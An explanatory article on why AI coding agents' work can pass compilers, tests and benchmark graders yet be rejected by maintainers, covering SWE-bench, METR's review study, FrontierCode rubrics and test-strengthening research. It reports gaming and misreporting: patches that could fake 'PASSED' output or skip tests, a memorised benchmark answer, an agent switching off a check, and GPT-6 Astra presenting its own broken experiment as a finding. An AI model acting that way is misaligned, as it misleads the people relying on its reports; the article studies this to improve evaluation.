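# Overseeing AI work whose flaws pass every automated check

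## What compilers, linters and tests can and cannot show

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit a software project's files, run commands and see the output. Given a task in ordinary language, often a bug report, it returns a patch, which is a proposed set of changes to the existing code. On a platform such as GitHub, the patch arrives as a pull request, and a person responsible for the project, called a maintainer, decides whether to merge it. Agents can write patches much faster than people can read them, so maintainers and AI developers rely on automated checks, which are mechanical tests that take little effort to run. A hidden flaw is a defect in work that passes every check applied to it. Code with hidden flaws may be hard to maintain, vulnerable to attack or inconsistent with the design of the system it joins. Hidden flaws also occur in research and data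 analysis, but researchers have measured them best in software.

### What each check establishes

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run. If it succeeds, the code follows the language's grammar and, in many languages, its declared types are consistent. Python does not check types until the program runs, so many Python projects add a type checker, which looks for places where a function would receive a type of value it does not accept. A linter searches the code for patterns that usually indicate a mistake or a breach of house style, such as an unused variable. A static analyser traces how values could move through the program, for instance from a web form into a database query.

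Unlike these tools, a unit test runs part of the program. It calls one piece with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A continuous integration service runs all the checks whenever someone opens or updates a pull request.

A function meant to return the average of a list of numbers can compile, match its declared types, contain no pattern that the linter looks for, and return 3 for the list 2, 4, yet still crash on an empty list. The type checker misses the crash because it checks only a narrow property of the program, although its result holds for every run. Tests can check almost any behaviour, including this one, but only for the inputs that somebody thought to try.

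Django, a widely used open-source framework for building websites in Python, has a typical set of checks. Django's *Unit tests*, a guide for contributors, describes a single command that runs the test suite, a linter, tools for formatting and import order, and a spelling check on the documentation. By default the tests run on SQLite, a small database that needs no setup, so tests specific to another database do not run. Django's continuous integration also reports which changed lines the tests executed, but according to the guide, executing a line "doesn't guarantee the line is well-tested".

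### The SWE-bench grader

Researchers grade coding agents with the same tools. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests in those files before and after applying the developer's fix. Tests that failed before the fix and passed after it, called fail-to-pass tests, represent the behaviour requested in the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both times, check that existing behaviour still works. The researchers discarded tasks that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install or run, which left 2,294.

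An agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. The grader applies the tests and the agent's patch to that code and runs the relevant test files. It counts the task as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test succeeds.

This rule is strict about tests, but the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so often only a single test checks whether the new behaviour is right. The pass-to-pass tests also come only from the files that the original pull request edited, so they do not check for damage elsewhere in the project. SWE-bench's *Harness API*, the documentation of the current grading code, describes two precautions that even this simple rule needs. The code counts a fail-to-pass test that does not run as a failure, because otherwise a patch could succeed by making the tests skip. It also compares the log with the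 exit status of the test command, since a patch can print its own "PASSED" lines.

Later benchmarks use the same scheme. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists successors to the original benchmark that cover other programming languages, issues that include images, and longer tasks, as well as SWE-bench Verified, a version with more reliable tasks.

### Passing and being acceptable

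Any check can accept work that does not meet the real goal (a false positive) or reject work that does (a false negative).

When Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench, they took particular care to avoid false negatives. If the human fix introduces a new function and the tests call it by name, an agent that picks a different name will fail however good its patch is, so they removed tasks whose logs showed signs of this problem. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which presents an automatic pipeline for building such tasks, describes a related case in which the tests cannot start before the fix because a function or dependency is missing. Including those tasks can make models look less able than they are. False positives are harder to find because a bad patch that passes produces no error message to investigate.

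The figure usually reported for an agent is its pass rate, the share of tasks on which its patch passes. A maintainer reviewing a passing patch needs to know the probability that it is acceptable given that it passes, or P(acceptable | passes). The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose one agent passes 50 tasks out of 100, with 40 acceptable patches among them, and a newer agent passes 80, with 48 acceptable. The pass rate has risen by 30 points and maintainers get eight more usable patches. But P(acceptable | passes) has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6, and maintainers now have 32 bad patches to find among the passing ones instead of 10.

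Bayes' rule shows what the number depends on:

P(acceptable | passes) = P(passes | acceptable) × P(acceptable) / P(passes)

The likelihood that a passing patch is acceptable depends on both the tests and the source of the patches. Suppose a test suite passes every acceptable patch and one in five unacceptable ones. If 90% of incoming patches are acceptable, about 98% of the passing ones are. If only 30% are acceptable, the figure drops to 68% with the same tests. Passing a suite that worked well for a team of careful developers may therefore be weak evidence that a patch from another source is acceptable.

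### How flaws escape

The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, lists nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Ordinary tests mainly check functional suitability, which is whether the software does what it should. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, covers correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security. It leaves out the standard's other characteristics because they can rarely be measured on a single function or project.

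Researchers and working programmers rank these qualities differently. In *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025) reviewed 109 papers and held two workshops with practitioners. Security was the most studied quality, covered in 33.6% of the papers, compared with 17.2% for maintainability and 12.9% for readability. The practitioners ranked maintainability and readability highest. Part of the reason may be that security and speed are easier to check. A tester can try an exploit or time the code, but has no equally convenient test for readability.

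A flaw can get past the checks in four ways. Often the behaviour was testable but nobody had tested it. One SWE-bench task, django-14122, asks that a default sort order stop affecting how the database groups rows. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) examines a patch for it that passes the task's only fail-to-pass test and all the designated regression tests, but breaks existing behaviour that none of those tests cover. One more test would have caught the flaw if someone had thought of the case.

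More tests of that sort don't help when the flaw is structural and doesn't change what the program does now. For example, an agent may copy forty lines into a second file instead of calling the function that already contains them. The program behaves the same either way, so tests of its current behaviour can't detect the duplication. The problem appears later, when somebody corrects one copy and misses the other.

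Some flaws appear only under attack. A login page that pastes the visitor's text into a database query works for ordinary names but goes wrong when a visitor types database code instead. A test suite written around legitimate use doesn't include that input. Static analysers detect some of these patterns, but only those someone has programmed them to find.

The last way depends on intent or conventions that nobody wrote down where the agent or the tests could use them. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which certain methods must pass errors up to their callers. A patch that handles the error inside the method can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the maintainers. Such a rule is a design constraint, which governs how programmers may make a change, beyond what the change must do. Developers seldom document these constraints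 and mostly mention them in passing while reviewing each other's code.

In all four cases, the check misses the flaw whether a person or model introduced it accidentally or deliberately.

### The Django duplicate-rows bug

Real flaws can take more than one of these routes, as a long-running bug in Django shows. Django builds web forms from a description of the data. Where one record refers to another, the form shows a menu of candidates, which the `limit_choices_to` setting can restrict. In Ryselis's example, from *Admin form crashes when limit_choices_to query returns non-distinct results*, each order refers to a warehouse, and the menu should offer only warehouses linked to a branch whose title begins with "A". To find them, the database joins warehouses to branches and returns one row for each matching pair, so a warehouse with two matching branches appears twice in the menu. If the user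 picks that warehouse, the form crashes because the lookup code requires exactly one row and receives two.

Wesseling had reported the underlying bug years earlier in *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield*, with a patch attached. Wesseling's *limit_ForeignKey.3.patch* adds a single call, `.distinct()`, at the end of the query, which makes the database leave repeated rows out of the results. The patch passed all the tests, and the Django developer Luke Plant merged it.

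To drop repeated rows, though, a database has to compare them column by column. PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django supports, cannot compare values in its column type for geometric points. The user urandom reported in *Distinct queries will cause errors with some custom model fields* that the patch, which removed duplicate menu entries, made the database return an error whenever a model contained such a column. Another developer added in the same thread that on Oracle the patch broke references to any model with a long text field.

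On the developers' mailing list, Rekucki sketched a subquery that would compare only the rows' identifiers. Magee saw no obvious fix and, with a release close, suggested reverting the patch and accepting the older bug. Plant then reverted the patch.

The ticket stayed open for nearly ten years. In September 2011 a reviewer of a new attempt noticed that no test reproduced the failure behind the revert, and Wesseling replied that it was hard to test. A pull request in 2020 led to a proper comparison of three options: `distinct()`, removing the duplicates in Python, and a database construct called `Exists()`. The reviewers chose `Exists()`, which keeps a warehouse if at least one matching branch exists, so each warehouse appears once without the database comparing whole rows. The ticket's mail log, Django's *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield* (2011),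 dates the merge to 27 October 2020.

SWE-bench includes this issue. Yu and colleagues, who built a benchmark of design constraints called SWE-Shield, gave the issue to Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The agent returned `distinct()`, the same fix that Plant had reverted. It passed every test, so it counted as a correct solution under SWE-bench's rules.

Yu and colleagues take the case to show why evaluation must look at design as well as tests. The tickets also support a simpler reading. The failure is one of ordinary behaviour, and a test with a point column, run on PostgreSQL, would have exposed it. But writing that test requires knowing about point columns, and that information was in a later comment and a neighbouring ticket, not in the bug's own description.

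Even the query using `Exists()` was slow for at least one user. Achtemichuk reported in *MySQL performance regression in forms.models.apply_limit_choices_to_to_formfield* that it took about 25 seconds on a MySQL 5.7 database with 3.4 million user records. A maintainer could not reproduce the delay on MySQL 8 and closed the ticket, and Achtemichuk went back to the old version of the function. "Acceptable", in P(acceptable | passes), has to mean acceptable to the people responsible for the project given what they know, because no reviewer can certify more than that.

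### One signal, three uses

A test result is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal of good software. People use it to compare and train models as well as to decide what to merge. *SWE-Factory* describes a pipeline that turns reported issues into tasks for both benchmarks and training sets. In one trial, it produced 269 valid tasks from 671 issues, at an average cost of 4.5 cents per task. At that price, the number of test-graded tasks can grow quickly, and flaws that their tests miss can go uncaught in more model comparisons and training runs.

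Test pass rates are also becoming less useful for comparing models. The best model in the original SWE-bench experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues in 2023. According to Kadam, the leading system on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% by September 2026. OpenAI had stopped using that benchmark that February because its tasks had leaked into training data. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but pass rates near 100% can hardly distinguish one model from another, and they never distinguished models on qualities the tests leave out. On the Django issue, an agent that returns `distinct()` gets the same score as one that returns `Exists()`. If a developer trains a model on those test results, both patches also get the same reward.

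## How often experts reject work that passes

Tests cannot show how often a patch like `distinct()` passes them despite its flaws, so the people who maintain the projects have to review passing patches. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' verdicts, METR estimated that they would reject about half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

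### Four maintainers and 296 patches

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had already run many models on it, and METR used the patches from five of them: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on the testing tool pytest. Together they covered 3 of the benchmark's 12 repositories and 95 of its 500 issues. The agents' pass rates on those issues were close to their rates on the whole benchmark, so the sample was probably not unusually easy or hard.

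METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the repository as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated the patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

The maintainers reviewed the AI patches alongside 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged and that SWE-bench treats as correct answers. They accepted 68% of the human patches.

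Unlike in ordinary reviews, the maintainers had no linter or test results, because continuous integration would not run on such old copies of the code. METR instead told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. Two other differences helped the agents. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any, and it deleted stray debugging files beforehand.

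Of the 296 AI patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to check whether any were valid, because its main figures assume that maintainers would reject every failing patch. Those 31 patches covered 27 issues, and a valid patch had failed the tests on only one of them. This supports the assumption for this sample, although audits have found faulty tests in benchmarks of this kind.

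### Adjusting for the human patches

On average, the agents' pass rate was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of tasks on which maintainers accepted their patches. Maintainers accepted roughly a third to a half of the patches that passed, depending on the model.

But the same maintainers had also rejected 32% of the human patches their own projects had merged, so some of the gap must come from the reviewers. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by the rate for human patches. If maintainers accept an agent's patches on 34% of tasks and accept 68% of human patches, the agent's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test pass rate needs no correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

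For example, if an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks and has 25 patches accepted, the raw gap is 35 points. Dividing 25 by 0.68 gives about 37, which narrows the gap to 23 points. In METR's data, the average gap after this adjustment was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

The division rests on an assumption about how reviewers go wrong. It treats them as rejecting about a third of acceptable patches at random and never accepting a bad one. Suppose instead that they let through a fraction f of the bad patches. Then the share they accept, a, depends on the share that is truly acceptable, q:

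a = 0.68 × q + f × (1 − q)

If a is 34% and f is zero, q is 50%, as before. If reviewers accept one bad patch in ten, q is only 41%, so the adjustment may overstate the agents' performance. It may also understate their performance, because METR notes that reviewers may have recognised some of the human patches. If that led them to accept more of those patches, the 68% is too high and the agents' adjusted scores are too low.

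Forty-seven patches is also a small sample. A standard 95% confidence interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%. Across that range, the adjusted score of an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would vary from 62% to 42%. METR did not include this uncertainty in its own intervals.

METR also used a measure that doesn't require the division. It counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches met that bar. The raw gap on this measure was 23.8 points, almost the same as the adjusted gap in merge decisions. Two different ways of allowing for fussy reviewers therefore give a gap of about 24 points, and their agreement is better evidence than either figure alone.

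It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The agents' test pass rate rose 9.6 points a year faster than their adjusted acceptance rate, but the standard error was 5.5, so this is only weak evidence. The trend was also fitted to just five models. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. By METR's estimates, the gap widened over time on Sphinx and pytest but narrowed on scikit-learn.

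### Why the maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections mainly into three groups. Some patches did not fix the issue or had bugs of their own, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards.

The mix of problems varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its acceptance rate was barely higher because many of the attempts that would previously have failed the tests were now rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, even though it passed the tests on 61 issues, compared with 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

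A pass rate can mislead even when a model has improved, as Claude Opus 4's did. The model solved more issues as measured by the tests, but the number of patches ready to merge hardly changed. The improvement was still real, because a patch that works but needs tidying is better than one that fails, and a maintainer could probably finish it faster.

The agents in this study had one attempt, whereas a human contributor whose work is rejected usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot produce mergeable work, and it expects that better prompting and feedback could resolve many of the complaints about quality. The results also should not be read as a direct comparison of people and models, since the human patches had usually been through review before the projects merged them.

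The results are also getting old. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and more capable models may well leave fewer problems for a maintainer to find. Every agent ran in the same software framework on the same benchmark.

A smaller METR study from 2025 came first. It covered 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the work. Its tasks were much larger, with human solutions that changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the results are not directly comparable. In other work from 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer when they used AI, at a time when the best models could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. That result surprised many people, including METR, but it is slightly less surprising if many of those completed tasks still needed work before anyone could merge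 them.

### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a rubric

Reviewing 296 patches by hand takes maintainers a lot of time, and someone would have to repeat the work for each new model. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to record maintainers' judgement once and reuse it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote a rubric for each task, with weighted criteria meant to capture what they would require before merging a solution.

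Many of the criteria are mechanical. The grader runs hidden tests, and it also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail because the bug is still there. It can also check that the patch stays within certain files or below a certain size. A language model compares the patch with written instructions to assess readability and similar qualities. Another model adjusts the hidden tests when a sound solution uses different function names from the reference. Rejecting such solutions was one of the false negatives that worried SWE-bench's builders.

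Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge without it, or a non-blocker. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Cognition runs each model five times at each reasoning-effort setting, averages the five results, and reports the setting with the highest average.

A score is therefore the share of runs that clear every blocker, multiplied by the average share of the available weight that those runs earn. If 60 out of 100 runs clear every blocker and earn three quarters of the weight on average, the score is 45%. The share of runs that clear every blocker is never lower than the score, and is usually higher.

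One blocker in a C++ project rests on a fine distinction. The task requires a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and requires the rest of the code to use it. Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line of a long warning but wrote the remaining lines directly to the stream. The user sees the same text either way. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write somewhere else, only the first line will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

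Because models might exploit gaps in a rubric, Lu and colleagues had each rubric's author try to exploit it first. The author tried, as a lazy or hostile programmer might, to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution, and Devin looked for further tricks. The author also wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference, to check that the rubric accepted it, and four more solutions whose scores were meant to range from 0 to 100%. A Cognition researcher then reviewed every task by hand.

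It is hard to judge from outside how well this worked. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, in one place. In another, they report 81% fewer misclassifications, including false negatives, than other leading benchmarks, which is a different quantity. They base the figure on an analysis of agent runs. A more direct check would be to have maintainers review a new set of patches blind, as in METR's study, and compare their decisions with the rubric's results.

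Epoch AI's page on the next version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, lists the verdict on the benchmark's quality as "Not enough info". Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting the rubrics. Version 1.1 gives a run zero if the model looked up the answer online, but not for legitimate internet use.

Scores have risen quickly. At the launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cognition, puts Claude Fable 5 at about 30% on the hardest tasks. Cognition's team at first suspected a bug. Both companies have a commercial interest in the figure, which Anthropic uses in its publicity.

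Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on 27 October 2026, introduced a harder version. Compared with version 1.1, it draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines. It also puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug and a neighbouring part of the code has the same bug, the agent should fix both without being told.

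Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Both had scored about ten points higher on version 1.1. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, dropped much further, from 44.2% to 17.7%. Across the eight models that Cognition compared, the gap between the best and worst scores grew from about 11 points to 28. Models that look similar on short, well-specified tasks can apparently differ a good deal in how well they infer what a maintainer wants but has not written down, though the larger size of the tasks may explain part of the gap.

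### Research and design work at Epoch AI

Outside programming there is often no test suite, but a report or chart that looks finished can easily give the same false assurance. Epoch AI tried to measure this on the work its own staff do. Its test, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, has 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models received roughly the context a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

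In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff graded the models' results against the rubric they would apply to a colleague. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would hand a task over to a model at 100%, so it would have rejected every one of these outputs or sent it back for revision.

This 65% is not directly comparable to a FrontierCode score because Epoch gives partial credit. A model can score 65% without finishing a single task to the required standard. On FrontierCode, a patch that misses any blocker scores zero, so a model can reach 45.5% only by producing many patches that clear every blocker. Hong and colleagues also point out that the models may be meeting the easier criteria, in which case most of the difficulty would be in the remaining 35%.

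In the most serious failure described, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The experiment produced numbers and a conclusion, so only somebody who asked why so many runs had come back empty would have found the mistake. Claude Fable 5.1 failed more visibly in a design task. Although it was given many examples of Epoch's house style, it produced a chart so full of information that it was hard to read, while an Epoch designer had made a simple one.

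Models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement, such as designing an informative experiment or interpreting its results. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Even the two models that ranked highest on Epoch's index of benchmark results fell short, so leading on benchmarks did not mean that a model's work was ready to use.

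The choice of tasks makes the headline result look worse than it might have. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, "no model met the standard" describes only the remaining work rather than everything the staff used to do by hand.

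### When experts reject their own projects' past decisions

All three groups treat expert acceptance as closer to the real goal than a test result. But if maintainers reject about a third of the human patches their projects had merged, we can reasonably question what their acceptance measures.

Part of the 32% may be disagreement between people, since the maintainer who reviewed a patch for METR may not have been the one who merged it. The same person might also decide differently on another day, or the project's standards might have risen. Reviewers lacked test results and were looking at old issues, which could have made them more cautious. Each patch in the main comparison went to only one maintainer, so the data cannot separate these explanations. Giving the same patches to two maintainers, and to one of them again some months later, would help separate them.

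The disagreements were mostly about finishing work. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable. They seldom considered a merged patch worthless, and many of their objections might have been resolved with a small edit in an ordinary review.

A later reviewer who rejects merged code is sometimes right. Django's developers merged the `distinct()` patch but later had to revert it, so a maintainer who rejected it in a blind review would have made the better decision. Cognition found something similar when it audited its tasks. In 80% of them, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, often because reviewers had noticed subtle edge cases. One automated audit found a security vulnerability in a project's merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. The 80% is not an error rate, because Cognition also builds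 tasks from several pull requests or from new requests, whose solutions would differ anyway. Still, a past decision to merge is weaker evidence of quality than people assume when they use it as an answer key.

Experts may also favour what is familiar. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) asked 6,749 scientists to rate AI-generated ideas based on their own papers, and found that they preferred ideas similar to their own. Nobody has shown the same effect in these code reviews. If it exists there, hiding the author's identity would not remove it, because a sound design can look unfamiliar whoever wrote it. A rubric would make the preference more consistent but no more correct. Another maintainer of the C++ project might well have accepted the `LOG_WARNING()` patch with a comment.

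Expert acceptance is more reliable as an average over many patches than as a judgment of one, and the reasons for rejections matter as much as the number of them. If a maintainer says a patch has a bug, someone can settle the question by writing a test that fails. An objection to code quality is usually a prediction that the code will be harder to change later. METR's maintainers made many such predictions about patches that no project went on to use, so the predictions couldn't be checked against later work.

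## Stronger tests and formal specifications

Many of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected had ordinary bugs that another test could have caught, so the obvious response to hidden flaws is to improve the checks. Developers can write more tests or require a mathematical proof that the code meets a precise description of what it should do. Both find real flaws, but they are limited by how well someone has stated what the code is for.

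### Adding cases and comparing patches

The simplest improvement is to test more inputs. One SWE-bench task, from the plotting library seaborn, requires a curve-fitting function to tolerate missing values in its two columns of data, x and y. The project's test has values missing from both columns. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each column separately, then raised an error if the columns had different lengths. The patch passed the test but fails when only x has missing values.

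In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write such missing cases. They ran the new tests on the agents' patches and on the human fix, and reviewed any differences in the results by hand. In two overlapping subsets of SWE-bench, they found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 wrong patches that had counted as correct. On SWE-bench Verified, the new tests exposed 92 wrong patches, and another 79 had passed because the benchmark's software parsed the test logs incorrectly.

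A reference patch can also help to find the cases. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three agents. They first ran all of each project's tests, not just the files that SWE-bench uses, which exposed 68 faulty patches (7.8%). Their tool, PatchDiff, then traced which functions call the changed code, gave a language model the agent's patch and the human one, and prompted it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. To remove unreliable tests, PatchDiff ran each one 20 times on each patch.

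It found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches. In one case, the algebra library SymPy wrongly reported an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created a point in a certain mode. The agent switched off the check in that mode, which stopped the false error but also let through points that actually had imaginary coordinates.

A patch can differ from the human patch and still be correct, because the human patch may include choices that the issue never required. When Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches, they judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. They extrapolated from the 22 to estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong. If the undecided patches were all wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. Judging the differences was harder than finding them, because the issue descriptions were often too vague to settle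 which behaviour was right.

### Properties and deliberate faults

In property-based testing, a tester states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs to look for a violation, so no reference patch is needed. *Formal*, an open-source property checker, gives the example of a false rule that reversing a list leaves it unchanged, for which the tool returns the list 0, 1 as a counterexample. For compression software, a useful rule is that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original. The tester doesn't need to know the correct compressed version of each file, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also obeys the rule.

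Mutation testing looks for gaps in the tests. A tool plants small faults in working code, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus, and runs the tests on each faulty copy. If every test still passes, someone needs to write a new test that catches the fault.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied this to SWE-bench Verified. A language model first wrote extra tests, including some for relevant lines that no test had run. It then produced faulty versions of the human fix that still passed the original tests. Three models voted on whether each version behaved differently from the fix, and the system generated tests to reject those that did. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (about 20%) from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

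The first batch of extra tests exposed wrong patches on 190 tasks. Adding tests for unexecuted lines raised that only to 198, while adding tests based on planted faults raised it to 251. This supports the warning in Django's guide that running a line of code doesn't mean testing it well. In one Django task, 25 patches passed a database password to another program without first converting it to text. The original test ran that line, but only with a password that was already text, so it never exposed the crash that a numeric password causes.

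The search for relevant lines covered only the function or class that the human fix had changed, so it could miss damage elsewhere. In a Django example from *Probe to Generate* (2026), the tests check a function that escapes special characters in web text, but not the link-making code that depends on its output.

Tests are also weaker evidence once an agent has used them to revise its work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, describes an experiment in which models revised patches using AI-written tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed those tests before revision, but 50 of them failed the benchmark's withheld tests. After revision, 251 passed the AI-written tests, but 64 of them failed the withheld tests. Revision therefore produced 8 more patches that passed both sets and 14 more that passed only the AI-written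 tests.

### When tests reject correct work

Requiring every patch to pass an added test can only shrink the set of accepted patches, and the test may reject good ones. Yu, Cao and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the human fix, and corrected them before reporting their results. Wu and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers used AI-written tests to filter patches. By the benchmark's standard, 47.8% of the patches that passed the filter were correct, but the filter had rejected four fifths of the correct patches.

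*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the same problem in tests written by people. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description never mentioned.

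SWE-bench's builders tried to screen out tasks whose tests rely on names missing from the description, but one task still has this problem. It asks for a change that lets pyreverse, a diagram tool, read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three problems in a SymPy function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

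The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which its model often failed. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, and the remaining tasks may have faults too. These faults remained even though three engineers had checked each task when OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified. METR, by contrast, found almost no valid patches among those that had failed the tests. The results are compatible because METR's sample came from three projects and an over-strict test can also reject patches that are wrong for other reasons.

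Over-strict tests can reward memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from Django's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. After AI agents investigated each flagged task, a researcher judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. *swe bench pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about an independent audit of the full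 set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

The engineers blamed over-strict tests, incomplete or misleading descriptions, and tests that let unfinished work pass. They identified lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. The best models had already passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. A lenient test, a lucky guess or a memorised answer could explain such a pass.

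### Proofs and incomplete specifications

Even a large test suite tries only some of the possible inputs, while formal verification covers all of them. A developer writes a specification in a logical language, usually as a precondition, which states what must be true of the input, and a postcondition, which states how the output must relate to it. The next step is to write a program and a proof that, for every input meeting the precondition, the output meets the postcondition. Software such as Lean, Rocq or Dafny checks the proof. A language model can write the proof without anyone having to trust the model, because the checker rejects any faulty step.

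The checker cannot tell whether the specification expresses what the developer wanted. Suppose a developer specifies a sorting function with this postcondition:

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so none can be out of order, and the proof takes one line. The obvious repairs leave room for other wrong programs:

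| What the specification requires | Program that satisfies it | Output for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output is in order | Return an empty list | empty |
| Also, output is as long as the input | Return that many zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Also, every output value occurs in the input | Repeat the smallest value | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output is in order and contains each value exactly as often as the input | A real sorting function | 1, 2, 3 |

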